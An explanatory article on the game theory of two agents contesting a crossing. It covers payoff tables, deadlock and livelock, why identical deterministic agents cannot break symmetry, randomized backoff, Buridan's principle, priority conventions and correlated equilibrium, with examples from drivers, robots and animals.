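# Deadlock at a crossing when two agents each claim priority, and what breaks it

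## The crossing game and its terms

Two cars reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment, one from the south and one from the east, and the middle has room for only one of them. If one driver goes and the other waits, both get through within seconds. If both go, they brake hard and stop nose to nose, and if both wait, neither gets through. The same problem occurs at doorways and on one-lane bridges, between robots in a warehouse aisle, and between animals that want the same patch of ground. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats these as closely related versions of one small game. The game fits in a table with four cells, one for each combination of the two drivers' choices, and the table shows how two sensible drivers can stall at a crossing that either could have driven through alone without delay.

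### The conflict over space

Road safety researchers have long used the term traffic conflict for a situation in which two road users will collide unless one of them changes speed or direction. Drivers who slow down early may never be on a collision course, but they still have to settle who goes first. Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Defining interactions*, proposed the broader term space-sharing conflict for situations in which an onlooker can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. They call the contested place the conflict space.

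Whether there is a conflict depends on the observer. When a driver sees a pedestrian walking towards the road with eyes on a phone, the conflict is obvious to the driver but does not exist for the pedestrian, who has not seen the car. A conflict also ends separately for each person, when that person stops thinking that both are heading for the same spot at the same time. Two drivers can therefore both think the conflict is over while each is certain of going first.

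Markkula and colleagues call an encounter an interaction only when at least two road users adjust their behaviour to the conflict. If a pedestrian waits for a car whose driver neither slows nor looks, only the pedestrian has adapted, so the two have not interacted. Game theory suits cases where both sides adapt.

### The payoffs

In the crossing game, two drivers each pick Go or Yield without knowing what the other has picked. The good outcomes are those in which exactly one goes. The payoffs are illustrative figures for seconds lost compared with an empty road, and most of what follows depends only on their order. The left number in each cell is driver A's.

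| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −30, −30 | 0, −3 |
| A yields | −3, 0 | −6, −6 |

When one driver goes and the other yields, the first loses no time and the second loses 3 seconds. When both yield, each loses 6 seconds waiting for the other to move. When both go, each loses 30 seconds to emergency braking and backing up.

The game is symmetric because swapping the two drivers leaves the payoff table unchanged. Guyer and Rapoport (1969), in *Information effects in two mixed‐motive games*, counted 78 different games of this size in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. Only 12 of them are symmetric. Drivers with symmetric payoffs can still differ in other ways, such as which one arrived first or which one is coming from the right. Any difference that both drivers can observe and use to take different roles is an asymmetry.

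A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. The cell where A goes and B yields is an equilibrium, because A would lose 6 seconds instead of none by switching to Yield, and B would lose 30 instead of 3 by switching to Go. By symmetry, the cell where B goes and A yields is also an equilibrium. The other two cells are not, because either driver could save 6 seconds by going when both yield, or 27 by yielding when both go.

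Each equilibrium wastes 3 seconds in total, against 12 when both yield and 60 when both go. A bystander who cared only about traffic flow would have no preference between the two equilibria. The drivers do, because each would rather be the one who goes. As Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, point out, games of this kind have no strongly stable solution, since the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. The disagreement is over 3 seconds, and a driver who presses the point and meets another doing the same loses 27 more than by giving way. (There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each driver chooses between Go and Yield at random with fixed probabilities.)

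### Chicken and Leader

The table resembles the one for chicken, the game in which two motorists drive at each other and the one who swerves loses face. In both games, each player's best result is to keep going while the other yields, and the worst result for both is a crash. The games differ when both players yield. Two chicken players who both swerve come out even, which each prefers to swerving alone, but two drivers who both yield at a crossing each lose more time than if only one had yielded.

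The usual name for the crossing's ordering comes from Anatol Rapoport's *Exploiter, leader, hero, and martyr* (1967). Rapoport set aside eight of the twelve symmetric games as trivial, because in those both players want the same outcome most. That left four, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. He started each one from its "natural" outcome, where both players choose the action whose worst result is least bad. At the crossing, a driver who yields loses at most 6 seconds and one who goes can lose 30, so two cautious drivers both yield.

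If one of the two waiting drivers goes, that driver saves 6 seconds and the other saves 3, because following a car that moves is quicker than waiting for one that doesn't. Rapoport called a player who shifts in this way a leader, because both players gain but the one who shifts gains more. In chicken, the player who shifts by refusing to swerve is an "exploiter", who gains at the other's expense. In both games shifting is risky, because if both players shift, both lose.

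Fort and Sicardi, in *Evolutionary Markovian Strategies in 2 x 2 Spatial Games*, explain that chicken becomes Leader when mutual yielding becomes worse than yielding alone. In their example, two drivers are on opposite sides of a busy one-way road when a small gap opens in the traffic. It is better for one of them to take the gap than for both to wait for a gap big enough for two.

In the crossing table, the switch happens when each driver loses exactly 3 seconds if both yield. Suppose two drivers who have both yielded hesitate for a while, and then one of them goes, with equal chances for each. On average, each loses the hesitation time plus half of the 3-second wait, so a loss of 6 seconds corresponds to 4.5 seconds of hesitation. If they hesitate for less than 1.5 seconds, a driver loses less time on average when both yield than when yielding alone, and the crossing becomes a game of chicken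 even though pride plays no part.

Pride leads to the same result by making it worse to yield alone. If a driver loses face by giving way, and minds that more than waiting another 3 seconds, yielding alone is worse than both yielding. The same goes for reputation. A driver who passes the same junction every day, among people who remember who backed down, may expect that giving way now will mean giving way all month. Strangers who will never meet again, and who only want to get home, are closer to playing Leader.

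The shape of the road doesn't determine whether a crossing is a game of Leader or chicken. Merrick and Shafi list drivers at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge as an example of Leader. Reed, Cooke and colleagues (2024), in *Narcissistic and dependent traits and behavior in four archetypal 2-person, 2-choice games*, used a single-lane bridge to illustrate chicken, and told participants that swerving alone meant losing face. They illustrated Leader with two cars merging into one lane, where the loss was time. Players earned between 0 and 30 cents, following each game's payoff ordering.

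With no message from the other player, people behaved almost identically in the two games, with 70% swerving in chicken and 68% waiting in Leader. Such caution would not reliably clear a junction. If the Leader players had been paired at random, both would have waited in about 47% of pairs and both would have driven forward in about 10%. One car would have gone and the other followed in only 43%.

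Play in the two games differed once players received a message from their partner. In Leader, the share who waited fell to 17% when the partner promised to wait and rose to 91% when the partner announced that they were driving forward. In chicken, neither message made a detectable difference. This is odd, because a player who believes the message has the same best reply in both games. Perhaps people trust a fellow driver at a merge more than a rival in a test of nerve, though the experiment can't show whether this is the reason.

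Biologists study the game of chicken under the name Hawk–Dove. Two animals contest something of value V. A hawk fights for it and a dove only displays. A hawk that meets a dove takes everything, two doves get half each on average, and two hawks risk an injury whose harm, C, is greater than V.

| Outcome for one player | Crossing game (Leader) | Chicken | Hawk–Dove payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes while the other yields | best | best | V |
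| Yields while the other goes | second | third | 0 |
| Both yield | third | second | V/2 |
| Both go | worst | worst | (V − C)/2 |

In the hawk-dove game, a dove that meets a hawk gets nothing. A driver who yields at a crossing while the other goes still gets across, 3 seconds late, so yielding alone ranks much higher in the crossing game. If both drivers yield, they are only delayed, whereas two doves have something to share.

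For some purposes, the difference between Hawk–Dove and Leader hardly matters. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* places them in one category because both have two equilibria in which the players act differently and a mixed one in which they follow the same strategy. Findings about animal contests carry over to crossings if they depend only on this pattern, but not if they depend on the payoff when both back down.

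The distinction shows, for example, when the same two agents meet repeatedly. Two neighbours who reach the same crossing every morning could take turns, with an average delay of 1.5 seconds each. Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, conjecture that repeated play tends towards alternation when the payoffs for going alone and yielding alone add up to more than twice the payoff each agent gets when both yield. This always holds in Leader, where both of those payoffs are higher than the payoff for mutual yielding. In chicken it depends on the numbers. Taking turns is little help to strangers who won't meet again.

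### Who believes what

Drivers at a junction usually act on who they think has priority rather than working out payoffs. Suppose each driver goes if they believe they have priority and yields if they believe the other driver does. The two drivers' beliefs can then combine in four ways.

| A believes priority belongs to | B believes priority belongs to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A goes, B yields |
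| B | B | B goes, A yields |
| A | B | Both go: a mutual claim |
| B | A | Both yield: a mutual deferral |

When the drivers agree on who has priority, they reach one of the two equilibria, whether or not they are right about the rule. Drivers who misremember a rule in the same way still pass each other without trouble, but even a good rule fails if each driver reads it differently.

Two drivers can both claim priority without either being irrational. If A is sure of having priority and expects B to respect it, A expects to lose no time by going and 6 seconds by yielding, so A goes. B reasons the same way from the opposite belief. In a mutual deferral, each driver expects the other to go, so each yields and expects to lose 3 seconds rather than the 30 they would lose if both went. In both cases, each driver makes the best choice given what they expect, but their expectations are wrong. Markkula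 and colleagues cite research that found a driver's assumption that another would yield to be a key factor in fatal crashes at intersections.

A driver's belief about who has priority doesn't determine what the driver does. Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, distinguish having the right of way from using it. A driver who has it may claim it or relinquish it, and a driver who doesn't have it may go anyway. Two drivers who agree about the rule can still both stop if the one with priority chooses to yield and the other obeys the rule.

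### Deadlock, livelock and collision

A deadlock is a standstill in which neither agent passes, whether it began with both claiming priority or both deferring. Sarkar and colleagues describe both kinds. In their example of the first, a pedestrian with the right of way steps onto a crosswalk just as a car turns across it. Each sees the other, stops, and waits for the other to go. The pedestrian finally walks round the back of the car.

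For Sarkar and colleagues a deadlock is a momentary state on the way to something else. Computer scientists and roboticists mean something harder to escape. Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describes a deadlock as an endless blockage and relies on four conditions that the computer scientist Edward Coffman and colleagues formalised in 1971. Translated to the road, they are roughly these:

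- Only one car can occupy the contested space at a time (mutual exclusion).
- Each car keeps the ground it has while it waits for more (hold and wait).
- Nobody can take that ground away (no preemption).
- Each car is waiting for the other (circular wait).

Two cars nose to nose on a one-lane bridge, with neither driver willing to reverse, meet all four conditions for deadlock. Two polite drivers at the edge of an empty crossing don't, because neither holds space the other needs, and the standstill ends as soon as one of them moves. Mutual claims therefore tend to be harder to undo than mutual deferrals, even when nobody gets hurt, because someone has to give up space they already hold.

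In a livelock, the agents keep moving or changing their decisions, which can look like progress at a glance, but neither gets through. In Müller's example, two warehouse machines reach for the same shelf, detect each other, retreat, and then try again. At a crossing, two stopped drivers may both creep forward, brake, and wave each other on.

A collision is different from either, because the agents have failed to stop in time. The 30 seconds in the payoff table represent a near miss, in which the drivers brake in time but then have to untangle themselves. A crash would be far worse. Putting −3,000 in that cell would not change the order of the outcomes or the two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other yields. It would give each driver a much stronger reason to avoid a mutual claim, but still no way of telling which of them should wait.

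## Why identical reasoning cannot decide who goes first

A driver who wants to avoid a standoff might try to predict what the other driver will do and then do the opposite. This fails if the other driver reasons the same way, because if one concludes that they should go, the other will too.

### Identical agents make identical moves

Two delivery robots of the same model reach opposite ends of a one-lane bridge at the same moment. Suppose that four things are true:

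- Both run the same deterministic program, so the same memory and the same sensor readings always lead to the same action.
- Both start with the same memory.
- The scene looks the same from either end, and goes on looking the same for as long as the robots behave alike.
- Both act at the same instants.

At each instant, both robots run the same deterministic program, which takes a robot's memory and sensor reading and returns an action and an updated memory. At the first instant, the two robots have the same memory and the same reading, so the program gives them the same action and the same new memory. Because they acted alike, the scene still looks the same from both ends, so their memories and readings match again at the second instant. The same reasoning applies to every later instant, so the robots always act alike.

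This limits the robots to two cells of the payoff table, where both go or both yield, so they can never reach a cell where one goes and the other yields. The same proof holds however sophisticated F is, even if F uses game theory and simulates the other robot exactly. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version in which each agent's action is rational, because it would succeed given some reply from the other, but the two actions together still fail.

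The example uses a bridge because each robot there has the other straight ahead. When two cars reach a crossing, one from the south and one from the east, the driver from the south has the other car on the right, and the driver from the east has it on the left. Their views differ, so the proof applies to them only if they ignore which side the other car is on.

Choosing which of two robots crosses a bridge first is an example of leader election, the computer science problem in which a group of connected computers has to pick exactly one of its members as leader. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that identical computers arranged in a ring can't do this with a deterministic program if they have no names or numbers to tell them apart. The chapter *Leader election* in James Aspnes's lecture notes proves this by the same induction as above: as soon as one computer declares itself leader, so do all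 the others.

Angluin's result also applies to networks other than rings. According to *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, by Boldi, Shammah and colleagues, she showed that election is impossible whenever a network looks, from every position in it, just like a smaller network. For example, a ring of eight computers looks from the inside like a ring of four, so each computer has a double on the far side that receives the same messages and does the same things.

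Boldi and colleagues also point out that two computers joined by a single link can't elect a leader if they act in step, but they can if only one can act at a time. The one that acts first changes the information available to the other. Some robot designers deliberately introduce such differences in timing. In the method described in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno, 2025), each robot periodically revises its plan for passing the others, and a random offset for each robot keeps them from all revising at once.

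### The odds for two identical drivers

The proof covers only deterministic agents. Two drivers who choose at random can use the same strategy and still act differently, and the crossing game has one equilibrium in which both drivers randomize with the same probabilities. To find it, suppose B goes with probability p. If A goes, A loses 30 seconds when B also goes and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of 30p. If A yields, A loses 3 seconds when B goes and 6 when B yields, for an average loss of 3p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 3p.

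A is willing to randomise only if 30p = 6 − 3p, because otherwise A would always choose the option with the smaller value. This gives p = 6/33 = 2/11, or about 18%. The game is symmetric, so A also goes with probability 2/11.

| Outcome | Probability | Average loss per driver | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 81/121 (67%) | 6 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| Exactly one goes | 36/121 (30%) | 1.5 seconds | 0.45 seconds |
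| Both go | 4/121 (3%) | 30 seconds | 0.99 seconds |

Each driver's expected payoff in this symmetric equilibrium is −60/11, or about −5.45. A driver who always yields to one who always goes loses only 3 seconds, so each driver would do better under a rule that always favoured the other.

Agreeing on a better probability beforehand would save each driver less than a tenth of a second on average. If both go with the same probability p, each loses an average of 33p² − 9p + 6 seconds, which is smallest at p = 3/22, where the loss is 5.39 seconds. The agreement wouldn't hold anyway. If one driver goes that rarely, the other loses 4.1 seconds on average by going and 5.6 by yielding, so each would be tempted to go more often than promised.

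A more severe crash makes stalling more likely. If each driver loses 3,000 seconds when both go, the equilibrium probability of going drops to about 1 in 500, and both yield in 99.6% of encounters. The expected loss barely rises, from 5.45 seconds to 5.99, because the drivers almost never collide.

Better reasoning does not resolve the deadlock, even if both drivers are rational and each knows the other is, as game theorists usually assume. A rational player rules out an action if another is better whatever the opponent does. But going is better against a driver who yields, and yielding is better against a driver who goes, so neither driver can rule out either action. Looking further ahead does not help. Suppose A expects B to yield and so plans to go. A then realises that B has reasoned the same way and will also go, so A switches to yielding, and B does the same. Each further step of reasoning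 makes both drivers switch again.

Each agent's wish to go first is only part of the trouble. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) studied repeated coordination games in which the players have identical preferences but are still uncertain how their partners will choose among several equilibria. In some of their examples, once the players' choices happen to fit together, they treat that as a precedent to follow. Strangers at a crossing have no precedent, and even one past encounter may not be enough to decide who goes first. If A went first yesterday, the agents could do the same today, or they could take turns and let B go first.

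### Trying again at random

Retrying does not break the deadlock if both robots follow the same retry rule. If both robots on the bridge reverse, wait exactly two seconds and set off again, they meet in the middle again, and this repeats until someone intervenes. The retry rule is part of F, so the proof covers it. A more elaborate rule, such as waiting two seconds, then five, then three, fails for the same reason. So does a random number generator if both robots start it from the same seed, because it calculates its numbers from the seed by a fixed procedure. The robots need to draw different random numbers.

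Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, showed this for the dining philosophers, Edsger Dijkstra's puzzle about programs that share resources. Several philosophers sit round a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the chopsticks on both sides to eat. If they all pick up the chopstick on their left and hold on to it, nobody can eat.

Lehmann and Rabin proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee that identical philosophers avoid deadlock if they start in the same state and have no central coordinator. Suppose the philosophers act in turn round the table, one small step each. If the table looks the same from every seat before a round, it still does afterwards. There aren't enough chopsticks for all of them to eat at once, so none of them ever eats. Acting one at a time, which was enough to separate two linked computers, doesn't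 separate the philosophers.

In their solution, a hungry philosopher flips a coin to choose the left or right chopstick, waits for it and picks it up. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher takes it and eats. If not, the philosopher puts the first one down and flips again. The probability of deadlock, in which somebody is hungry and nobody ever eats again, is zero, even if an adversary who has seen every flip so far decides who acts next. An individual philosopher can still starve while the neighbours eat.

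A zero probability of deadlock puts no limit on the wait. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic systems, cites a bound that Nancy Lynch, Isaac Saias and Roberto Segala proved. If philosophers who are trying to eat never wait more than one time unit for a chance to act, someone starts eating within 13 units with probability at least 1/8. The chance that everybody is still waiting is therefore at most (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, after 130 units and about two in a million after 1,300.

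No randomised method can guarantee a result by a fixed time because, as Aspnes's chapter explains, it would have to work for every possible sequence of coin flips, including those in which all the agents' coins agree. If the flips were fixed in advance to one of those sequences, the method would become deterministic, and Angluin's result rules out such a deterministic method.

Herescu and Palamidessi (2001), in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, showed that Lehmann and Rabin's coin-flipping method doesn't work for every arrangement of philosophers and chopsticks, and proposed one that uses random priorities. The bridge is closer to the simpler problem of two programs that must never run the same protected piece of code at the same time. For that problem, *Symmetric and economical solutions to the mutual exclusion problem* also finds no deterministic symmetric solution, but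 gives several probabilistic ones for two programs.

Early Ethernet networks used random retries on a large scale. Many computers shared one cable, and if two of them transmitted at once, neither message got through. After a first collision, each computer randomly waited 0 or 1 time slots. After a second it chose from 0 to 3, after a third from 0 to 7, and so on up to a maximum of 1,023, and it gave up after sixteen failed attempts. Two computers pick the same slot with probability 1/2 on the first retry, 1/4 on the second and 1/8 on the third, so all three retries fail once in 64 times. Widening the range makes the computers wait longer but separates them better when many are competing. Network engineers could accept even odds of another collision on the first retry because a collision wasted only a fraction of a millisecond. Drivers who stand to lose 30 seconds should be far more reluctant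 to move, which is why the equilibrium probability in the crossing game is 2/11 and not 1/2.

Some planners for automated vehicles include a random step of this kind. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (Pruekprasert, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) simulates vehicles that choose their acceleration by computing a Nash equilibrium, using an order of priority that each vehicle maintains for itself. This can leave every vehicle waiting, typically when one has arrived from each of the four directions. A vehicle detects a deadlock when all of them are stationary and its predictions about the others have been exactly right. If it ranks itself first, or had already detected the deadlock at the previous step, it ignores the equilibrium with probability 0.25 and accelerates at 10 metres per second squared.

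When two vehicles draw at the same step, exactly one moves with probability 37.5%, neither moves with probability 56.25%, and both move with probability 6.25%. The chance that both move would matter a good deal outside a simulation, since 10 metres per second squared is roughly the acceleration of a falling stone. When four vehicles draw at once, two or more move about 26% of the time.

*Imagined Potential Games* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies randomness before agents get stuck. Identical simulated agents in symmetric positions could deadlock, so the simulator gave each one randomly chosen settings, such as how much distance to keep from others. If they got stuck anyway, it picked one agent at random and either increased its safety distance or had it plan as though the others would always yield. In tests with randomised starting positions and goals, the agents succeeded in 20 of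 20 runs in a narrow hallway and 19 of 20 at a T-junction, compared with 14 and 11 for a standard collision-avoidance method. The tests compared whole planning methods, so they don't show how much the randomness contributed. The design also relies on a simulator to pick one agent out of several, which two strangers meeting on a bridge don't have.

Random settings may not be enough to prevent deadlock. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) analysed robots that avoid collisions by making the smallest safe change to their intended motion. Symmetric starting points and goals led them into deadlock, and giving the robots different control settings did not always prevent it. Random noise could help, but it was not guaranteed to.

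### Buridan's Principle and near ties

Two cars almost never reach a crossing at precisely the same instant, but a rule that whoever arrives first goes first still can't always settle who goes in time. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) shows that a discrete decision, such as go or wait, can't always be made within a fixed time if it depends on a quantity that varies continuously, such as the difference in arrival times. The name comes from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan and the story of an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either one.

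Let d be the number of seconds by which A arrives before B, and consider where A's car is two seconds after the later arrival. If d is 3, A is well into the crossing. If d is −3, B got there first and A is still behind the line. Lamport assumes, as physicists generally do, that a physical system's later position changes continuously with its starting conditions. As d goes from 3 to −3, A's position must then pass through every point between those two positions. So for some range of arrival times, A's car is partway over the line after two seconds, neither properly going nor waiting. A limit of ten seconds or a minute would also leave such a range, though perhaps a very narrow one.

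Lamport argues that stopping when in doubt, which people often propose, doesn't solve the problem, because the driver must first decide whether there is doubt, and that decision also depends on a continuous quantity. An extra safety rule doesn't help either, because the argument makes no assumption about how the driver decides.

Whether indecision causes a collision or only a delay depends on whether everyone can stop. In Lamport's main example, a driver at an unguarded railway crossing has to decide whether to cross before a train arrives or wait for it to pass. The train keeps coming, so for some range of arrival times it hits the car. He contrasts this with two people walking towards each other who have to pass on the left or the right. They can stop before they bump into each other, but there is no limit to how long they might take to get past. Two drivers approaching a crossing are like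 the walkers if they are going slowly enough to stop, and more like the driver and the train at higher speeds.

Noise makes it impossible to arrange a lasting tie on purpose, but it doesn't stop one from happening by accident. Nobody can balance a ball on a knife edge, because tiny vibrations knock it off. Yet as Lamport points out, if the ball lands near the edge by chance, a vibration is as likely to keep it up as to tip it over.

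In a simple model, the chance that the drivers are still undecided falls quickly with time. Let the encounter's lean towards one order of passing range from −1, where B clearly goes first, to 1, where A does. Suppose each driver responds to the other in a way that doubles any lean every 0.2 seconds. A lean of 1/8 then takes three doublings, or 0.6 seconds, to become a decision. A lean of 1/1000 takes about 2 seconds, and a lean of zero never produces a decision. If the starting lean is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the chance that the drivers are still undecided after t seconds is 2^(−t/0.2). That is about one in a thousand after 2 seconds and one in a million after 4, but it is never zero.

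Lamport describes the same exponential decline in computer circuits. A computer has to detect at each step whether an outside device has just sent a request. If the request arrives at an awkward moment, a wire that should carry 0 or 5 volts can end up at 2.5, and some circuits may then read it as a 0 and others as a 1. Engineers give the circuit longer to settle, until this failure is much less likely than other computer failures. Lamport knew of no comparable estimate for drivers. He thought accidents from pure indecision at railway crossings must be very improbable, but couldn't say whether that meant once a year or once in an eon.

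Robot designers can deliberately make a small difference between two robots grow. In the controller described in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026), each robot keeps a running number, speeding up when it is positive and slowing down when it is negative. The number depends on which robot is on course to enter the contested space first, and in an exact tie it stays at zero. Small departures from zero fade while a conflict is mild, but as the danger of collision grows, feedback between the robots' movements amplifies them. One robot speeds up a little, the other slows down a little, and each change strengthens the next.

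Sinhmar and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, the robots settle on an order in finite time, without collision, deadlock or livelock. One condition is a small initial difference between the robots, which sensor noise or uneven timing would normally supply. Their result is compatible with Lamport's argument that, for any given deadline, some differences are too small to settle the order in time.

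A robot can avoid part of the problem by drawing its random number before it reaches the bridge. Lamport notes that computers can read their own stored data reliably because each stored bit is clearly 0 or 1 when read. A robot with a stored draw can therefore decide promptly whether to try going first. It still has to judge whether the other robot has started to move, and near the moment of starting, that judgment again depends on a continuous quantity.

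## How rules assign priority, and how both agents come to claim it

Usually, one of two drivers at a junction arrived first, is on the other's right, or has a green light. A priority rule uses that existing difference to decide who goes and who yields, whereas flipping coins creates a difference between agents who lack one. The rule works as long as both drivers look at the same difference and see it the same way.

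### Differences that need not affect the payoffs

The difference that a rule uses to assign priority doesn't have to matter to anyone. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) sorted the differences between two animals in a contest into three kinds. One animal may have more to gain, such as an owner that has already built a nest on its territory. One may be bigger or better armed. Or they may differ in a way that changes neither the value of the prize nor the likely winner of a fight, such as when one discovered a resource and the other came late. They called this an uncorrelated asymmetry, though they doubted that any real difference has no effect at all. But if such a difference could settle a contest, it could explain why one animal backs down even when the differences in strength or motive are too small to explain it.

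They showed that it could by testing whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone follows it, no rare alternative does better. When the harm from injury outweighs the value of the prize, the stable strategy for indistinguishable animals in Hawk–Dove is to fight with a fixed probability. Once the animals can tell owner from intruder, that strategy is no longer stable, but two others are. One is to fight as owner and retreat as intruder, which biologists call the bourgeois strategy. The other is to retreat as owner and fight as intruder.

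The payoff table shows the same result for the crossing. It assumes that everyone follows the rule that whoever arrives first goes first, that everyone can see who that is, and that each driver is first half the time. It lists the payoff, in seconds, for a single driver who departs from the rule.

| The driver's strategy | When first | When second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 0 | −3 | −1.5 |
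| Always yield | −6 | −3 | −4.5 |
| Go with probability 2/11 | −4.9 | −7.9 | −6.4 |
| Always go | 0 | −30 | −15 |
| Follow the reverse rule | −6 | −30 | −18 |

Going with probability 2/11 was the equilibrium for drivers who had nothing to distinguish them, but here it loses a driver more than four times as much time as following the rule. If everyone followed the reverse rule, under which the later arrival goes first, a driver who insisted on "first come, first go" would be the one losing 18 seconds. The payoffs don't favor either rule, as long as all drivers follow the same one.

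Real differences often affect payoffs, but both rules can still be stable. A loaded lorry loses more time than a car by stopping, yet if everyone expects cars to go first, the lorry driver still does better to yield than to meet a car in the middle. Maynard Smith and Parker called a rule that favours the contestant with less to gain "paradoxical". In their model of a waiting contest, a population that already follows a paradoxical rule can keep it, but one that starts out ignoring the difference evolves towards the common-sense rule, because an animal that persists when it has more to gain does better than its neighbours from the start.

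A rule also depends on what happens to those who break it. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, point out that a convention based on roles is stable only if the fight that would follow a breach is damaging enough. Animals that keep to the convention normally never have that fight. The driver who arrives second yields because they would lose 30 seconds if both went, but lose only 3 by yielding. If they would lose only 2 seconds when both went, they would go too and the rule would collapse.

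### A fair traffic light

When nothing about the drivers distinguishes them, an outside device can decide who goes first. Suppose a traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances for each. If both obey, they are in one of the two equilibria where one goes and the other yields, so neither gains by disobeying, even without police present. Each driver loses 3 seconds half the time, or 1.5 seconds on average, compared with 5.45 seconds when both choose at random. No other signal could lower their combined loss, because it is 3 seconds per encounter and no cell of the table has a smaller total.

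The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. Each player sees a private signal before acting, and the players' signals may be related. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player gains by departing from their own signal while the others follow theirs. With a fair traffic light, each driver can work out the other's signal from their own, but in chicken, players can do better when they can't. Suppose each player gets 7 points for daring alone, 2 for swerving alone, 6 if both swerve, and 0 in a crash. A fair light gives each player 4.5 points on average. If a referee instead draws one of three equally likely cards (A dares, B dares, or both swerve) and tells each player only their own part, each averages 5. A player told to swerve can't tell whether the other will dare, so they expect 4 points from swerving and 3.5 from daring.

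Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that such play can arise without a referee. He assumed that each player does what is best given their own information, and that they share a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Their behaviour, taken over everything they might have seen, then forms a correlated equilibrium. The players need not flip coins, and any randomness in the result reflects each one's uncertainty about what the others will do. For two drivers, the signals could be what each saw on the way to the crossing.

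With the payoffs in the table, this limits how often two such drivers can both go. Going and yielding have the same expected payoff when the other driver goes with probability 2/11, so a driver should go only if the chance that the other goes is no higher than that. For every encounter in which both go, there must be at least 4.5 in which only A goes and 4.5 in which only B goes, so both go in at most one encounter in ten. A similar calculation shows that both can yield in up to 69% of encounters. If two drivers both go more often than one time in ten, at least one of them is making mistakes, or they started with different assumptions.

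### Misjudging who came first

Under "first come, first go", each driver has to judge the difference in arrival times, and near a tie their judgments can easily differ. In a simple model of how often this happens, A's true lead is d seconds, and each driver perceives that lead with some error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about two-thirds of them fall within σ of zero. Each driver goes if they see themselves ahead and yields otherwise.

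If A's true lead is σ, A correctly sees itself ahead with probability 84%, and B wrongly sees itself ahead with probability 16%. Both then claim priority with probability 0.84 × 0.16, or 13%. Both defer if A is wrong and B is right, which has the same probability. In this model, mutual deferrals are therefore as likely as mutual claims at every lead.

| A's true lead | Only A goes | Only B goes | Mutual claim | Mutual deferral |
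|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| σ | 71% | 3% | 13% | 13% |
| 2σ | 96% | under 1% | 2% | 2% |

If drivers typically misjudge the gap between arrivals by half a second, a lead of one second prevents nearly all mutual claims. Fog, a parked van or a late view into the side road would make these errors larger, and the same lead would then prevent fewer mutual claims.

Drivers who go whenever they see themselves ahead are not being very careful. When a driver sees only a tiny lead, the other driver is about as likely as not to have seen themselves ahead too. That chance is well above 2/11, so yielding is better. Suppose both drivers know σ and considered every lead equally likely before they looked. In the symmetric equilibrium, each goes only on seeing a lead of more than 0.64σ. For a driver who sees a lead of exactly 0.64σ, the chance that the other has also seen a lead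 of more than 0.64σ, in their own favour, is 2/11.

At a true tie, careful drivers of this kind both go only 7% of the time instead of 25%, but both yield 55% of the time. Even when one of them has a true lead of σ, both yield in about a third of encounters. Yielding this often is sensible when both going is five times as bad as both yielding.

Maynard Smith and Parker saw the same weakness in animal conventions. An animal may attack because it believes it has the favoured role, such as owner, and find that its opponent believes the same of itself. They analysed a population of large and small animals in which the larger always wins a fight but each animal misjudges the difference in size a third of the time. The rule "fight if the opponent looks smaller, back off if it looks larger" was stable while the harm from injury was between about a fifth of the prize's value and 18 times that value.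 Above that range, always attacking an opponent that looked smaller was no longer worthwhile. When opponents looked equal, the stable rule was always to fight if the harm was less than the prize's value, and never to fight if it was more than 8/3 of that value. No animal in the model ever mistakes a larger opponent for a smaller one, which would be the worst kind of mistake.

### Errors in one's own favour

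Errors that favour oneself lead to mutual claims much more often than random errors do. Suppose each driver misjudges the lead by σ in their own favour, on top of the random error. At a true tie, each now claims priority with probability 84%, so both claim it in 71% of ties and both defer in only 3%. When one driver has a true lead of σ, both still claim priority in 49% of encounters, and with a lead of 2σ, both do so in 16%.

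People do seem to have a bias of this kind, though a smaller one. Tang and McBeath (2019), in *Who hit the ball out?*, seated pairs of students with a divider between them. When a light flashed, each student touched a sensor on the back of the other's hand, and then both said privately who had touched first. When the touches were simultaneous, the students had a 67% chance of saying their own came first. On average, a student's own touch had to come 51 milliseconds after the other's for the two to seem simultaneous.

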